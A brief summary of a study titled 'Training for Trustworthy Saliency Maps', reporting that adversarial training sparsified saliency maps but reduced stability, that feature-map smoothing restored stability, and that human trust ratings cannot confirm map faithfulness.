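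*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser but sometimes removed relevant parts of the object. It also made the maps less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the feature maps during adversarial training restored much of the stability and kept the saliency maps sparse. People rated the resulting saliency maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, although such ratings can't show whether a map matches what the network does.
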